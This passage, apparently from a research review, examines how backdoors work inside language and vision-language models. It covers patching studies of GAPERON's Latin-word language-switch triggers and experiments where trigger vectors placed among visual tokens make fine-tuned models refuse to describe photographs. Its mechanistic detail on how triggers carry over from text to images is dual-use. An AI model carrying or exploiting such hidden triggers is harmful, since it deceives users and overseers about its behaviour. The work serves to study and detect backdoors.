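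The method is also slow because each component and position needs its own run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. Testing every visual token in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B separately would take 576 × 32 = 18,432 runs for one image.

### Heads shared by triggers and languages

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues applied activation patching to GAPERON, a family of text-only models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. GAPERON's developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue in German.

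The researchers made ten fake triggers for each real one, matching the number of tokens in each word. Using 1,000 English passages, they copied each attention head's average output with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. They then looked for the heads that normally represent the output language by comparing, without a trigger, a passage in the target language with the same passage in English.

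They took the ten heads with the largest effects from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of different heads in the two sets together. If the sets share $x$ heads, the index is

$$J=\frac{x}{20-x}$$

In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five of the ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six shared). Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

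Italian and Spanish served as controls, because GAPERON has no triggers for them. Text in these languages activated many of the same heads, so the heads aren't a product of the backdoors. For the most strongly shared head, the cosine similarity between its output when a trigger is present and its output when the text is naturally in that language was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 for French in the 1B model. Between French and German, the similarity was closer to zero.

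Removing the shared heads had less consistent effects. It made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both after a trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models, so the French backdoor in those models doesn't seem to need the heads it shares with ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it.

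The comparison with random heads is also too easy a test. Both experiments measure the probability of a French or German word, so any head near the output that promotes such words would score well in both, regardless of how the model detected the trigger. The strongest trigger heads in the 8B model are mostly in the upper third of the network, where such heads would be expected. A stricter baseline would be the overlap in heads between two unrelated changes in output, such as a switch to French and a switch from prose to code.

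Detecting the trigger seems to be a separate step. When the researchers patched whole layers, they found that information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth, usually at the trigger's last token. No ordinary text requires a response to those particular Latin words, so training presumably had to create this detection step, and the evidence for reuse concerns the processing that follows it.

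### From the trigger to the output

Kulumba and colleagues, from the same research group, traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at its last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The MLP in the last layer is then mainly responsible for turning the signal into French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

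Other backdoors can depend much more on single heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) flattened the attention of individual heads in the most important layers of text-only models, and the attack success rate dropped by 38–60%.

The researchers trained probes to distinguish French from English using GAPERON's hidden states. The probes identified real French in every layer, but in many middle and late layers they classified triggered text as English. The hidden states still carried the trigger's signal, since replacing the state at the last position with one from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect at each of the three layers tested with English words as the baseline.

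This limits the claim of reuse. If the trigger simply activated the model's normal representation of French, the probes should have detected it early. Instead, the backdoor seems to use a separate signal through much of the model and to join the normal circuits for producing French near the output. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English, but they found no stable direction of that kind in layers 16 to 29. They also trained their probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. The results show that these probes did not detect the signal, which is a weaker claim than orthogonality.

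A visual trigger could work in a similar way. In Zhang and colleagues' LLaVA example, the attacker's word became the top prediction long after attention had changed. A signal that doesn't resemble the target text until late in the network would explain this delay. Patching could detect such a signal in the middle layers even if the logit lens can't.

### Reaching a text backdoor through visual tokens

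In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor learned from text alone also responds to image input. They used LoRA to tune 13 vision-language models on text without images, putting trigger words and phrases in the questions. The vision encoder stayed unchanged, and text-only examples don't train the adapter that connects it to the language model, so an ordinary photograph should produce the same visual tokens as before.

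They then left the trigger out of the question and replaced 10% of the visual tokens with the trigger's word vectors. The table shows how often some of the models refused to describe ordinary photographs when the trigger was a made-up word. The last row shows an additional model with a different design.

| Model | Trigger in the question | Trigger among the visual tokens | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
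| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral, 7B) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna, 7B) | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one token produced a refusal in 99% of cases in the smaller Gemma model and 56% in the Mistral version of LLaVA. The result for InternVL is uninformative because that model refused to describe any photograph even without a trigger.

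The transfer works because words and visual tokens share one hidden space. Leaving aside normalisation and position, a visual token that equals the trigger's word vector gets the same key and value in the first layer as the word in the question. An attention head that responds to the word can therefore respond to the visual token too. In Llama 3.2, the language model receives image features through separate cross-attention layers instead of in the same sequence as the words, and the backdoor didn't fire even with 90% of the image features replaced. This fits the explanation, though Llama 3.2 is only one model of this type.

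Wang and colleagues propose that the content of the trigger's vectors matters much more than their position. This holds best for single words. In the Mistral version of LLaVA, a two-word phrase that always opened the question in training had no effect when placed among the visual tokens. The model refused in 100% of cases when the phrase was in the question alone, but in only 3% when it was also among the visual tokens. Extra copies shouldn't stop the backdoor if a copy anywhere were enough, so position or order evidently matters for some triggers. It also mattered in GAPERON, where scrambling the tokens within the Latin words destroyed the effect.

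The experiments lack a control that replaces the same visual tokens with the vector of a harmless word. A model that has learned to refuse might do so whenever its image input looks odd. The single-token results make this less likely, since replacing one token leaves nearly all of the image intact.

The researchers also produced actual pictures that activated the text backdoor in five of eight backdoored models, succeeding on 4% to 100% of the photographs they tried. These pictures are weaker evidence about the shared space, because a comparison method that did not use the trigger word also succeeded in three of the eight models, including on every photograph for the model with the 100% rate. Testing the same pictures on a clean fine-tuned control would show whether their effect depends on the backdoor.

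These results make it plausible that a vision-language model could inherit a backdoor from the language model it is built on, and that images could then activate it. Wang and colleagues didn't test inheritance, because they planted their backdoors in finished vision-language models. Developers often train the language model further when they join it to an image network, as with the original LLaVA, and this might weaken an existing backdoor.

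An image can therefore activate a backdoor even when poisoning has left the features of ordinary images unchanged. The attack doesn't need to overwrite features or add a shift to the adapter's output. Poisoning changes how the language model responds to a particular vector.

### The patching experiment that is missing

Researchers have used patching to study other behaviour in vision-language models, but apparently not yet backdoors. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to all visual tokens and restores one component at a time to find out why models report objects that aren't there. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits objects or their attributes in the picture, which keeps the comparison image realistic. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same image with two different prompts, copies activations between the two runs in both directions,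 and counts how often the answer changes.

The choice of positions to patch matters more in these models than in GAPERON. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that patching only the last position left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, and patching only the text changed at most 2%. In three larger models, patching the image tokens alone reproduced the full effect.

Researchers could test whether the GAPERON result carries over to multimodal models by using a LLaVA model in which a patch triggers a refusal. They would run the model on each photograph twice, once with the trigger and once with a patch of the same size that isn't the trigger. Copying each head's output from the triggered run into the other run, at the visual tokens and at the text positions, would show which heads make the refusal more likely. A second experiment, without patches, would find the heads behind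 ordinary refusals by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. If the backdoor reuses the refusal circuit, these two sets of heads should overlap far more than the heads for refusal overlap with those for an unrelated behaviour. Removing the shared heads should also weaken both kinds of refusal.

If the attacker trained only the adapter, the poisoned model and the clean fine-tuned control share the same language model. Researchers can then run both on the same triggered photograph and copy activations between them, which isn't possible with GAPERON. This would show whether the common shift towards the target text that *ProjLens* describes acts through the refusal heads or has little to do with the backdoor.

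The experiment should include the MLPs as well as the heads. In GAPERON, an MLP made the largest contribution near the output, so a small overlap between heads could mean that the shared part of the circuit lies outside the heads.
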